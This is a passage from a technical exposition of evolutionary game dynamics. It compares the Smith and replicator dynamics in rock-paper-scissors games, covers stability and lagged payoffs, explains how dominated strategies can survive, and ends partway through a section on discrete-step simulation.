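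If play in the standard game with w = l = 1 starts at 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, the payoffs are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the average payoff is zero. Under the Smith dynamic, agents move from Rock to Paper at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, from Scissors to Paper at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and from Scissors to Rock at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
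| Growth rate, replicator | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Share after a step of 0.1, replicator | 0.495 | 0.309 | 0.196 |
| Growth rate, Smith | −0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Share after a step of 0.1, Smith | 0.482 | 0.330 | 0.188 |

Both dynamics move the population towards Paper, so one step doesn't show how differently they end. Under the replicator dynamic, the proportional growth rates add up to −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. This sum is the rate of change of the logarithm of the product x_R x_P x_S, so the product stays at 0.03. The population circles the equilibrium along a closed curve, and each share varies between about 18% and 52%. Under the Smith dynamic, Ψ is 0.066 and falls at a rate of 0.03, so the population spirals inwards.

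For any w and l, the product changes under the replicator dynamic at the proportional rate

(3/2)(w − l) Σ_i (x_i − 1/3)².

The product of the three shares rises towards its maximum of 1/27 at the equilibrium in the good game, stays constant in the standard game and falls towards zero in the bad game. The next table compares this rate with the two parts of the change in Ψ, all from the same starting shares.

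| | Good (w = 2, l = 1) | Standard (w = l = 1) | Bad (w = 1, l = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ at the start | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.136 |
| Change in Ψ from changing payoffs | −0.191 | 0 | +0.126 |
| Change in Ψ from switching | −0.120 | −0.030 | −0.104 |
| Total change in Ψ under Smith | −0.311 | −0.030 | +0.022 |
| Proportional growth of the product under the replicator | +0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |

In the bad game, switching still lowers Ψ, but the changes in payoffs raise it by more. If Ψ rises in a simulation of the Smith dynamic, either the game isn't stable or the simulation is inaccurate.

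Near the equilibrium, all shares are close to one third, so the positive parts in the Smith equation combine in pairs, and each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average of the three payoffs. To a first approximation, this is the replicator dynamic at three times the speed. A small deviation rotates around the equilibrium at √3(w + l)/2 radians per time unit, while its size shrinks at the proportional rate (w − l)/2. In the bad game this rate is negative, so the deviation grows.

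Neither dynamic converges in the bad game, but they fail in different ways. Under the Smith dynamic, the only rest point repels the population. With three strategies, the state has two independent shares, and by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded path in two dimensions that stays away from rest points approaches a closed loop. All three strategies remain in use on this loop, because agents who compare payoffs directly quickly return to a rare strategy once its payoff is high.

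Under the replicator dynamic, the product of the moves' population shares falls towards zero, and the population passes ever closer to states in which everyone makes the same move. Each time, the move that beats the common one is rarer than before and takes longer to spread by imitation, so the population spends longer near each of these states than it did near the last.

In the standard game, play only rotates around the equilibrium under the first approximation, and the Smith dynamic converges because of smaller terms that the approximation leaves out. Near the equilibrium, Ψ is proportional to the square of the distance, but it falls at a rate proportional to the cube. Each halving of the distance therefore takes about twice as long as the one before. Starting from a distance of 0.1, measured as the square root of Σ_i (x_i − 1/3)², the first halving takes about 6 time units and the next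 about 13. Someone running a short simulation could easily mistake this slow convergence for permanent cycling.

Long-run averages don't distinguish the two dynamics in the standard game, because each move's share averages one third under both. Over a full replicator cycle, each share returns to its starting value, so its growth rate, which equals the move's payoff, averages zero. All three payoffs can average zero only if the moves have equal average shares.

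The same difference arises in many other games. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if agents interact only with members of other populations, as buyers do with sellers, a stable game is always of the borderline kind, where Σ_i z_i dF_i equals zero. In a zero-sum game of this type with an interior equilibrium, the replicator dynamic keeps H constant and never converges from any interior state that is not an equilibrium, whereas the Smith dynamic converges from every such state.

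### Evolutionarily stable states

Biologists usually look for evolutionarily stable states, which Maynard Smith and Price defined in 1973 for games of random matching. A state x is evolutionarily stable if it satisfies two conditions. No other state y may do better against x than x does against itself. If y does equally well against x, then x must do better against y than y does against itself.

In the Hawk-Dove game, every mix earns the same against the half-and-half population. Against a population with a share y of Hawks, the half-and-half mix earns more than that population's own average by

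(½ − y)(1 − 2y) = 2(½ − y)²,

which is positive unless y is one half. The equilibrium is therefore evolutionarily stable.

Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a random matching game with an interior evolutionarily stable state is strictly stable. The population converges to that state from every starting point under the Smith dynamic and from every interior starting point under the replicator dynamic.

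If an evolutionarily stable state leaves some strategies unused, it may attract only nearby populations. In the game where A's payoff is 10x and B's is 3, the state where everyone uses A and the state where everyone uses B are both evolutionarily stable. At each state, the strategy in use has a strictly higher payoff than the other, and by continuity it still does at nearby states. Under both dynamics its share can only rise there, so the population returns after a small disturbance.

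Local stability is harder to prove for states that mix several strategies and leave others unused. Sandholm proved in 2010 that these states are locally stable under every impartial pairwise comparison dynamic if each unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use. The same condition was already known to be sufficient under imitative dynamics, so a modeller can use it without deciding which of the two kinds of rule agents follow.

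### Games in which no reasonable dynamic converges

A different rule might converge where the Smith and replicator dynamics cycle, but no rule with the usual properties converges in every game. The hypnodisk game, which has three strategies and a single equilibrium at the centre x*, is enough to show this. Near the centre, the payoffs, measured relative to their average, point directly away from it, as in a coordination game. Outside a larger circle, they point directly towards the centre. In the ring between, their direction turns gradually from outward to inward without the payoffs ever becoming equal.

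Under any continuous dynamic that satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity, the population keeps moving forever unless it starts exactly at the centre. Positive correlation forces it outwards near the centre and inwards outside the larger circle, so it ends up in the ring. The ring contains no equilibrium, so by Nash stationarity the population can't rest there. The same holds for imitation dynamics that start in the interior.

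This proof covers the Smith dynamic, BNN and every mixture of imitation with direct comparison. Play can fail to converge even when a game has a single equilibrium, and Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that most of the games used to illustrate non-convergence have only one.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a related theorem in 2003 for games between a fixed number of players. They call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on her own payoff function and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Under mild smoothness conditions, no uncoupled dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, because players who don't know each other's payoffs can't always coordinate their adjustments. A convergence claim therefore has to specify the class of games it covers.

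### Payoffs that respond with a lag

The proofs so far assume that payoffs depend only on the current state. A navigation service may instead post a running average of recent travel times. If q_i is the posted payoff of strategy i, a simple model is

q̇_i = α(F_i(x) − q_i),

which makes q_i a weighted average of past payoffs with a mean age of 1/α. This is a gradual lag, and the results below don't cover a fixed delay such as yesterday's times shown today.

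Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamic Models and Evolutionary Dynamic Models*, handle such cases by analysing the agents and the payoff mechanism separately. They call a rule δ-passive if some non-negative function S of the shares and payoffs satisfies

Ṡ ≤ Σ_i ẋ_i ṗ_i,

where p_i is the payoff agents respond to. The Smith proof already contains this result. With p in place of F, Ψ changes by Σ_i ẋ_i ṗ_i plus the contribution from switching, which is never positive. This holds whatever mechanism produces the payoffs.

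The payoff mechanism must then satisfy a matching condition, which is that the integral of Σ_i ẋ_i ṗ_i over time stays below a fixed bound. The bound may depend on how the mechanism starts. Without a lag, every stable game meets this condition, because Σ_i ẋ_i ṗ_i is never positive. For running averages, Park and colleagues prove versions of it for linear games with a concave potential and, under technical conditions, for nonlinear games with a strictly concave potential. Congestion games often belong to one of these groups, and when they do, Smith's drivers reach equilibrium however slowly the posted times catch up.

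Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, and there a lag can destroy convergence even in the good game. Near the equilibrium, a deviation z under running averages follows

z̈ + αż = αcAz,

where A is the payoff matrix, and c is 1 for the Smith dynamic and 1/3 for the replicator dynamic. With w = 2 and l = 1, the equilibrium is stable only if α is greater than 13.5c. The average must have a mean age below 0.074 time units under the Smith dynamic and below 0.22 under the replicator dynamic. The replicator dynamic tolerates a longer lag because it reacts more slowly here. If the Smith dynamic includes a sampling factor of ½, its limit rises to 0.15. In the standard game, any lag makes the equilibrium unstable.

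Extrapolating payoffs can also prevent convergence. Park and colleagues simulated BNN agents playing standard rock-paper-scissors. The agents responded to current payoffs plus a small correction for the recent trend, and the population didn't converge.

*Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (Chen, Martins and Arcak, 2025) studies agents who delegate their decisions, such as investors who choose between fund managers. The managers may restrict themselves to certain portfolios. If the investors and each group of managers follow rules that satisfy Nash stationarity within their own limits, every rest point is an equilibrium among the allocations that the hierarchy permits.

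### When the current strategy sets the revision rate

So far, all agents have revised their strategies at the same rate. *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* considers firms that choose a new supplier for a machine part only when the old part fails. Firms with unreliable parts revise more often, so the switch rate depends on the current strategy and the rule is no longer impartial.

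In the paper, users of strategy i revise at rate λ_i but otherwise follow the Smith protocol. The sum Σ_i λ_i x_i G_i, up to a constant, replaces Ψ, and the question is how unequal the rates can be before switching might raise this sum.

An example with payoffs of 0, 1 and 4 shows where the limit comes from. The contributions G are 8.5, 4.5 and 0. Users of the worst strategy switch to the middle one at rate λ_1 × 1 and to the best one at rate λ_1 × 4. Apart from the common factor λ_1, each of them changes the sum at the rate

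1 × (4.5λ_2 − 8.5λ_1) + 4 × (0 − 8.5λ_1) = 4.5λ_2 − 42.5λ_1.

This is negative as long as λ_2 is less than about 9.44 times λ_1. The paper's numerical search over all payoffs for three strategies gives the same limit, so this example is practically the worst case.

The limit falls to 4.65 for five strategies and 2.93 for ten. For n ≥ 3 strategies, it is at least (n − 1)/(n − 2), and for two there is no limit. In the paper's example of three memory-chip makers, failure rates differ by a factor of at most 1.67 for industrial buyers and 2 for car makers, so convergence is guaranteed.

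If revision rates differ by more than these limits allow, the proof fails, but the population may still converge. In a potential game the limits don't matter, because a pairwise comparison rule satisfies positive correlation with any positive revision rates.

### Infinitely many strategies

Some strategies, such as prices, departure times and quantities, can take any value in a range. The population state is then a probability distribution over that range, and the mean dynamic describes how that distribution changes. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) extends the method of placing separate conditions on the agents and the payoffs to this setting, and treats the Smith dynamic as an impartial pairwise comparison dynamic here too.

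To simulate such a game, a modeller has to replace the range with a finite list. Anderson, whose theorem on finite periods appeared earlier, also proves that the long-run behaviour of the finite versions matches that of the continuous game as the list gets finer. This holds under the same mild conditions as before, provided that every finite version converges and there is no choice paralysis, so that one speed of convergence holds for lists of every length. The theorems don't establish how fine the list has to be.

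The theorems also fit direct rules more easily than imitation. Their main form assumes that agents draw candidate strategies from a fixed distribution, as under the Smith protocol, but imitators draw from the population itself, which changes over time. Anderson extends the theorems to changing distributions by assuming that the finite versions of the distribution approach the continuous one at every moment. For the replicator dynamic, this assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, although Oechssler and Riedel had already proved the result over finite periods for strategies in an interval.

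Anderson's example of choice paralysis uses the replicator dynamic. Agents choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose 1 when they meet someone with the same number. With n numbers to choose from, the payoff to number i is −x_i, where x_i is the share of agents choosing it. A population that starts with every number in use converges to equal shares. But the shares and the payoff differences that drive the change are both of order 1/n, so convergence takes roughly 100 times as long with 1,000 numbers as with 10.

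With a continuous range and a population spread smoothly over it, nobody meets an exact match, so all payoffs are zero and the distribution never changes, however uneven it is. An uneven distribution differs from the uniform one that the finite versions approach, but it is still a Nash equilibrium of the continuous game because no agent could gain by switching. Payoffs in this example jump at exact matches, which violates the conditions of the theorems, but Anderson argues that a smoothed version can get stuck in the same way.

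The Smith dynamic has the same problem in this game. Its switch rates are differences between shares, so they also shrink in proportion to 1/n, and in the continuous version every gain is zero.

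## Checking whether dominated strategies disappear

Game theorists usually delete strictly dominated strategies before they analyse a game. Such a strategy earns less than some other single strategy at every population state, so no well-informed player would choose it. A modeller who deletes it from a population game assumes instead that agents who follow a simple rule would eventually abandon it. They do under standard imitation, as long as some agents use the better strategy at the start. They also do under the Smith dynamic if play converges, because nobody uses a dominated strategy at a Nash equilibrium, but they may not if play keeps cycling.

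### Why standard imitation removes them

Suppose that strategy j always earns at least d less than strategy i. Under the replicator dynamic, their proportional growth rates are F_j − F̄ and F_i − F̄, so the logarithm of the ratio x_j/x_i changes at the rate

(F_j − F̄) − (F_i − F̄) = F_j − F_i ≤ −d.

The average payoff cancels, so the ratio x_j/x_i falls at least as fast as e^(−dt). With d = 0.1, it halves in about 6.9 time units or less. Since x_i can't exceed 1, x_j must approach zero.

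This argument holds even if the shares cycle forever, because j's share still falls relative to i's at every moment. But some agents must use i at the start, or j may survive indefinitely.

The same proof works for every imitative protocol that meets Sandholm's condition on net imitation rates, because strategies with higher payoffs then always have higher proportional growth rates. Dynamics with this property are called monotone. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits Akin (1980) with the result for the replicator dynamic and Nachbar (1990) with the extension to monotone dynamics. The result also applies repeatedly, so once a dominated strategy has nearly vanished, any strategy that is dominated in the remaining game vanishes too.

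A mixture of strategies can also dominate a strategy, and whether the dominated strategy then disappears depends on the exact form of the imitation rule. Suppose that two kinds of day are equally common. Strategy A pays 1 on the first kind and 9 on the second, B pays 9 and 1, and C always pays 4.5. An even mixture of A and B earns 5 every day, more than C, and under the replicator dynamic C disappears. But suppose that agents copy each person they meet at a rate equal to the square root of that person's payoff. The average rate is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for A and B but √4.5 ≈ 2.12 for C, so C takes over. Viossat attributes the general result to Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), who showed that a strategy dominated by a mixture can survive unless the copying rate is a convex function of the payoff, meaning that its slope never decreases as the payoff rises.

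Monotonicity is enough to eliminate strategies dominated by a single other strategy, but it isn't necessary. Under the rule in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, agents copy anyone whose last result was better, so a strategy can lose users even though its average payoff is higher. The paper proves that strictly dominated strategies still disappear. A dominating strategy does better against every opponent, so it wins at least as many comparisons with any third strategy as the dominated one does.

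The replicator equation removes dominated strategies only if growth depends on expected payoffs. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) weight payoffs by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, and the dominant strategy dies out instead.

### A twin and a feeble twin

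Under the Smith dynamic, a rare strategy can have a higher proportional growth rate than a common one with a higher payoff, so the ratio argument fails. This alone doesn't prove that a dominated strategy survives, since it might gain at some moments and lose more at others. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) built a game in three steps to prove that a dominated strategy can survive. They extended an argument that Berger and Hofbauer (2004) had made for the BNN dynamic in *Irrational behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics*.

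They start with bad rock-paper-scissors, in which a loss costs more than a win earns and the Smith dynamic leads to a permanent cycle.

Next they add a fourth strategy, Twin, which earns exactly what Scissors earns. Agents who do worse than Scissors consider Scissors and Twin equally often, so both gain the same number of users. When other strategies do better, however, each loses users in proportion to its share. Subtracting the two Smith equations gives

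ẋ_S − ẋ_T = −(x_S − x_T) Σ_j [F_j − F_S]+.

The gap between the two shares shrinks whenever some strategy has a higher payoff than Scissors. This keeps happening as play cycles, so the two shares become equal over time. For example, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, and the shares are 60% Rock, 10% Paper, 20% Scissors and 10% Twin. The payoffs are then 0.1 for Rock, 0 for Paper, and −1.1 for both Scissors and Twin. The sum in the equation is 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3, so the gap of 10 percentage points closes at 23 points per time unit.

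The equilibria of this game are the states with one third Rock, one third Paper and one third divided in any way between Scissors and Twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that these states repel the population, so from any other starting state it approaches a cycle around them. On this cycle, the combined share of Scissors and Twin repeatedly rises above one third, and half of that share is Twin, so Twin's share exceeds one sixth each time.

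The last step is to cut Twin's payoff by a small amount d at every state, so that Scissors strictly dominates it. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the weakened strategy a feeble twin. If d is small enough, the equations change so little that, by a general theorem about attracting sets, there is still an attracting set close to the old cycle. From most starting states, Twin's share still exceeds one sixth again and again. In a lopsided version of the game, one sixth can be replaced by any number below one half.

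Suppose that d is 0.1 and that Paper has become common, with 10% Rock, 60% Paper, 20% Scissors and 10% Twin. Rock's payoff is then −0.9 and Paper's is −0.5.

| | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Growth under Smith | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Proportional growth under Smith | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Proportional growth under the replicator | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Most of the newcomers are Paper users. One who draws Twin as her candidate sees that its payoff is 0.8 higher than Paper's and is likely to switch. She doesn't compare Twin with Scissors, whose payoff is 0.9 higher than Paper's. Twin therefore gains nearly as many users as Scissors, although it started with half as many. Under the replicator dynamic, Twin has no such advantage because agents meet half as many Twin users as Scissors users. Its ratio to Scissors therefore falls at a rate of exactly d.

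### The general theorem

This proof uses the exact form of the Smith and BNN protocols, or of close relatives with a different response to the gain. Since a modeller rarely knows that form, Hofbauer and Sandholm also proved a theorem that assumes only four properties:

| Property | What it requires | Rules it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in payoffs or shares change growth rates only slightly | Exact best response |
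| Positive correlation | Growth rates correlate positively with payoffs whenever shares are changing | Imitation or selection with random mutation |
| Nash stationarity | Shares stop changing only at Nash equilibria | Pure imitation |
| Innovation | Away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that pays most gains users | Pure imitation |

For every dynamic with these four properties, there is a game with four strategies in which, from most starting states, a strictly dominated strategy's share of the population stays above some positive number. The Smith dynamic has all four properties. Excluding mutation matters because random switching alone would keep every strategy in use.

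Hofbauer and Sandholm start with the hypnodisk game, in which every continuous dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity keeps moving. They use it instead of bad rock-paper-scissors because some dynamics converge in bad rock-paper-scissors. They then add an exact twin of the third strategy.

Without further assumptions, the twins' shares need not become equal, since agents might be biased against one of them. But innovation is enough to keep the third strategy's twin in use. If the twin disappeared, play would circle through states in which nobody uses it. At some of these states, the third strategy and its twin would tie for the highest payoff. By innovation, the twin would have to gain users there, which contradicts its having disappeared. Reducing the twin's payoff by a small enough amount then makes it dominated without eliminating it.

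The theorem is broad, but the cut d may be tiny because the modeller chooses both the game and d to suit a dynamic that is already fixed. Hofbauer and Sandholm defend the unusual payoffs of the hypnodisk game by noting that nonlinear payoffs are common in applications such as highway congestion. That is true, but standard congestion games have a potential, so the Smith dynamic converges in them and drivers abandon dominated routes. Their better defence is that the hypnodisk game is convenient but not necessary. For a particular dynamic, a modeller can start from any game in which play cycles, as in the proof for the Smith dynamic.

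### How bad a surviving strategy can be

Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the long-run cycles of the feeble-twin game to see how large the cut can be. They used payoffs of 0 for a draw, −2 for a loss and 1 for a win. For each level of Twin's share, the table gives the largest cut at which the share keeps returning to that level.

| Twin's share keeps returning to at least | Largest d, Smith | Largest d, BNN |
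|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

These are not small handicaps. A cut of 0.31 is almost a third of what a win earns, and 0.66 is about two thirds.

Twin survives larger cuts under the Smith dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own, whereas under BNN they compare it with the population average. Suppose d is 0.3 and the shares are 20% Rock, 30% Paper, 35% Scissors and 15% Twin. The payoffs are −0.1 for Rock and Scissors, −0.4 for Twin and −0.8 for Paper, and the average is about −0.36. Under BNN, nobody adopts Twin because its payoff is below average, and its share falls at a rate of about 0.08. Under the Smith dynamic, Paper users gain 0.4 by switching to Twin, so they join it at a rate of 0.12. Twin users leave for Rock and Scissors at a rate of 0.09, so Twin's share grows.

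The comparison also explains why Twin declines so gradually under the Smith dynamic. Twin disappears completely only if, throughout the cycle, its payoff is no higher than that of any other strategy in use. Under BNN, it disappears if its payoff never exceeds the average, which is a much easier condition to meet.

The limits depend on the game as well as the rule, so a modeller can't assume that a safe value of d in one game is safe in another. Berger and Hofbauer used BNN with a loss of 3 instead of 2, and in their simulations the dominated strategy disappeared from the cycle only at a cut of about 0.47.

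### Mostly imitation

A small weight on direct comparison is enough to rid imitation of its extra rest points, as shown earlier. The same small weight can also end the guarantee that dominated strategies disappear. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated agents who follow the rule

ρ_ij = (9/10) x_j[F_j − F_i]+ + (1/10)[F_j − F_i]+

in rock-paper-scissors with a loss of 1.1 and a win of 1. With an exact twin, almost every path led to a cycle on which Scissors and Twin had equal shares. When they made the twin feeble, the cycle moved slightly towards Scissors and the dominated strategy survived.

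Exact imitation's elimination of the dominated twin is fragile because imitation keeps the ratio of Twin to Scissors constant when their payoffs are identical. Any cut to Twin's payoff makes this ratio fall, but even a slight tendency to favour the rarer twin can make it rise again. With the earlier shares of 10% Rock, 60% Paper, 20% Scissors and 10% Twin, d = 0.1 and the new loss of 1.1, the imitative part lowers the logarithm of the ratio at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The direct part raises it at about 0.1 × 1.74 ≈ 0.17, so Twin gains on Scissors.

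If the weight on direct comparison is 1/100, Twin loses ground at these shares. But when its share has fallen to 1% and Scissors has 29%, the direct part raises the logarithm at a rate of about 0.43, while the imitative part lowers it at 0.10. A smaller weight therefore lets Twin become rarer before it recovers, but Twin doesn't vanish as long as play keeps returning to such states.

A quarter of revisions are direct and three quarters are imitative, even though the weight on direct revision is only 1/10. The formula leaves out the sampling factor, which is 1/3 because an agent has three other strategies to draw from.

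### Imitators who favour rare strategies

In Mertikopoulos and Viossat's view, dominated strategies can survive when a rule favours strategies for being rare or common, wherever agents find the candidate strategy. Dominated strategies survive under direct rules because these rules favour rare strategies. Standard imitation favours neither rare nor common strategies, but imitators who meet several people can favour either, as in the examples given earlier, so dominated strategies can survive under imitation too.

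In one of their protocols, an agent who meets someone with her own strategy learns little from the encounter, so she tries again. Suppose that she makes at most two attempts. The probability that a user of strategy i ends up considering strategy j is

x_j + x_i x_j = x_j(1 + x_i).

Let there be two strategies, of which the first always pays 1 and the second always pays u, with u between 0 and 1. Agents imitate success, copying at a rate equal to the other person's payoff. The flow into the dominated strategy is x_1 x_2(1 + x_1)u, and the flow out of it is x_1 x_2(1 + x_2). The two are equal when

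u(1 + x_1) = 1 + x_2.

Substituting x_1 = 1 − x_2 gives the share at which the dominated strategy settles:

x_2 = (2u − 1)/(1 + u).

| Payoff of the dominated strategy (u) | Its final share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% |
| 0.67 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 42% |

A strategy whose payoff is always a fifth less than the alternative's thus keeps a third of the population. Users of the common strategy often meet one another, so they make the second attempt more often, which brings more of them into contact with the rare strategy. With up to m attempts, the dominated strategy survives whenever u is greater than 1/m.

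Other protocols favour common strategies. Suppose an agent meets two people and keeps her strategy if either of them uses it too. If neither does, she picks one of them and copies him at a rate equal to his payoff. With two strategies, an i-user then considers j with probability x_j², and the dominated strategy, strategy 2, grows whenever u x_2 is greater than x_1. At u = 0.8, it takes over the population if its initial share is above 55.6%, and agents then keep it because everyone they meet uses it too.

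In both calculations, agents can switch to a strategy that pays less than their own, so the population can rest at states that are not Nash equilibria. If agents compare payoffs and switch only for a gain, a dominated strategy can't survive in a game with two strategies, because nobody leaves the better one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that a dominated strategy can survive in the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin. The dominated strategy's share can stay close to one half if the meeting rule favours rare strategies, and close to 100% from many starting states if it favours common ones.

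Another simulation used the feeble-twin game with payoffs of 0, −2 and 1. Agents made up to four attempts to meet someone playing a different strategy, and switched at a rate proportional to the gain in payoff. Twin, the dominated strategy, survived when its payoffs were cut by 0.04 and by 0.08.

In the rule described earlier, an agent picks at random from the strategies she has seen. If she then switches in proportion to the gain, the rule connects the replicator and Smith dynamics. When she meets only one person, it is pairwise proportional imitation, which produces the replicator dynamic. As the number m of people she meets grows, she sees every strategy in use, and the rule approaches the Smith protocol in the interior. The chance of considering a strategy equals its share when m is one or two, so rare strategies have an advantage only when m is at least three. In preliminary simulations,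 Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that dominated strategies survive less easily for small m than under the Smith dynamic.

The elimination theorem still holds for the protocols it was proved for, but knowing that people copy others is not enough to rule out dominated strategies. A modeller also needs to know whether people notice rare strategies in proportion to their use. For example, a farmer who visits several neighbours and remembers the most unusual crop notices rare crops more than their use would predict.

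### Survival needs payoffs that keep changing

Under the Smith dynamic, a dominated strategy can survive only if play doesn't converge. Play converges in potential games and in stable games with continuously differentiable payoffs, so dominated strategies disappear in these games, however small their payoff disadvantage.

Adding a feeble twin to rock-paper-scissors doesn't alter whether the game is stable. The payoffs depend only on the combined share of Scissors and Twin, and a constant cut has no effect on how payoffs change. The three versions of the game therefore give these results:

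| Version | Replicator dynamic | Smith dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Good (a win earns more than a loss costs) | Twin disappears | Play converges and Twin disappears |
| Standard (the two are equal) | Play keeps cycling but Twin disappears | Play converges slowly and Twin disappears |
| Bad (a loss costs more) | Play doesn't converge but Twin disappears | Play cycles and Twin survives if d is small |

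The changes in payoffs can also come from outside the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat consider a population whose environment alternates between two conditions. Strategy A has a payoff of 1 in the first condition and 0 in the second, B has 0 and 1, and C always has slightly less than B, so B dominates it. When agents were imitators who made up to four attempts to meet someone using a different strategy, C's average share was about 20% with a payoff 0.05 below B's and about 10% with a payoff 0.1 below.

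A dominated strategy survives under the Smith dynamic in this setting too. Whenever the second type of conditions returns, users of the first strategy can gain almost 1 by switching to the dominated one. A road that is useful only in winter could keep some traffic this way, even if a parallel road is always a minute faster. Daily congestion might converge under fixed conditions, but the equilibrium changes with the seasons.

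Persistent cycles also occur among people in the laboratory. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) observed distinct cycles in groups of eight who could adjust their strategies continuously but slowly. Their experiment supports the first step of the feeble-twin argument, that play cycles, but not the later steps, which require a fourth, dominated strategy.

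### Would people notice?

Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that agents wouldn't play a strategy they knew to be dominated, as Twin is by Scissors, but they doubt that agents would always know. Recognising domination requires comparing two strategies across all population states, and in a large game an agent may see only a few payoffs at a time.

People sometimes fail to notice that an option is dominated, even when the comparison is much easier. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at a US firm. The plans differed only in premiums and in how costs were shared, and nearly every plan with a low deductible cost more overall than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees chose dominated plans. Bhargava's slides for Brookings (2016) describe an experiment in which most people still chose dominated plans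 when they had only four options, which differed only in deductible and price.

This evidence contradicts the claim that people always notice dominated options, but it doesn't support the Smith dynamic's explanation of why dominated strategies survive. The ranking of the health plans didn't change as other employees switched, so agents following the Smith protocol would have compared the plans correctly, two at a time, and abandoned the dominated ones. The employees seem to have misjudged what the plans were worth, whereas Twin users in the model know both payoffs whenever they compare them.

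The model assumes that agents forget earlier comparisons. A Twin user who draws Scissors learns that its payoff is higher by d, and she may switch. Later, when she is using Paper, she can draw Twin and adopt it again. Someone who remembered a few such comparisons would soon avoid Twin if d were 0.66. If d were 0.05, she would find it harder to notice that Twin is worse, because payoffs on the cycle change by much more than that between revisions. Survival is therefore more believable for near-duplicates than for the worst strategies in Hofbauer and Sandholm's table.

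More information eliminates a dominated strategy only if agents use it precisely. Agents who always switch to the best strategy never adopt Twin, so its share declines exponentially. Under the logit dynamic, agents also survey every payoff but make small errors, and they divide almost evenly between two strategies that pay nearly the same. In the feeble-twin game, Hofbauer and Sandholm find that Twin's share repeatedly comes close to two sevenths (about 29%) when both the errors and the cut in Twin's payoff are very small. If the errors stay small and the cut grows, Twin's share falls quickly.

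A modeller who believes that people would recognise a strategy as dominated should remove it from the strategy set before using the Smith dynamic, because agents following the protocol have no way to rule it out.

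## Simulating in discrete steps and in finite populations

The convergence proofs assume infinitely many agents who revise at different moments, so that shares change smoothly. A simulation moves the population in discrete steps, and a real population is finite. Either difference can make play oscillate or get stuck even when the differential equation converges, and the Smith and imitation rules fail in different ways.

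### One step of the program

With steps of length δ, the share of strategy i changes according to

x_i(t + δ) = x_i(t) + δ(Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij).

The program repeats these operations:

1. Compute every payoff F_i from the current shares.
2. For each pair in which j pays more than i, compute the fraction of i-users who switch to j. Under the Smith protocol it is δ(F_j − F_i), and under pairwise proportional imitation it is δx_j(F_j − F_i).
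3. Multiply each fraction by x_i to get the flow, and compute all the flows before changing any share.
4. Apply the flows and advance the clock by δ.

When this update is used to solve the mean dynamic, it is the Euler method, and any effect of the step size δ on the outcome is an error. The update can also be the model itself if agents respond at the same time to the same information, as in Bielawski and colleagues' example of corporations that change their policies after yearly reports. In that case, swings caused by a long step are a prediction of the model.

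*Mean Dynamics* describes the version with individual agents. In each tick of the program, every agent revises with probability q. The program divides each gain by M − m, the largest payoff difference the game allows. In the unscaled equations, one tick is therefore a step of δ = q/(M − m) for imitation and δ = q/((n − 1)(M − m)) for the Smith dynamic.

### How long a step each rule allows

Take an anti-coordination game in which a share x uses strategy A, and A's payoff exceeds B's by k(p − x). The equilibrium is x = p, and k measures how strongly payoffs respond to the shares. In the Hawk-Dove game, k is 2 and p is 1/2. The Smith update is

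x + δk(1 − x)(p − x) when x is below p, and
x − δkx(x − p) when x is above p.

The imitative update is the same on both sides:

x + δkx(1 − x)(p − x).

The slope of the update at p is the factor by which one step multiplies a small distance from equilibrium. Between 0 and 1, the population approaches without overshooting. Between −1 and 0, it overshoots but still converges. Below −1, it moves away. Differentiating gives these slopes:

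| Rule | Slope just below p | Slope just above p |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 1 − δk(1 − p) | 1 − δkp |
| Imitation | 1 − δkp(1 − p) | 1 − δkp(1 − p) |

The Smith slopes differ because only B-users switch when x is below p, and only A-users when it is above.

A long enough step would push any of these slopes below −1, but a switching probability can't exceed 1. Under the Smith protocol, the largest gains occur when everyone uses the same strategy, so δkp and δk(1 − p) must both be at most 1. Neither slope can then be negative.

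For imitation, the answer depends on which probability the modeller caps. If an agent meets one person per step, the chance of copying that person, δk|p − x|, must not exceed 1. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, require only that shares stay between 0 and 1. With two strategies, this caps the whole switching probability, which includes the chance of the meeting. At p = 1/2 the limits are as follows:

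| Rule | What may not exceed 1 | Largest δk | Slope at that δk | Unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
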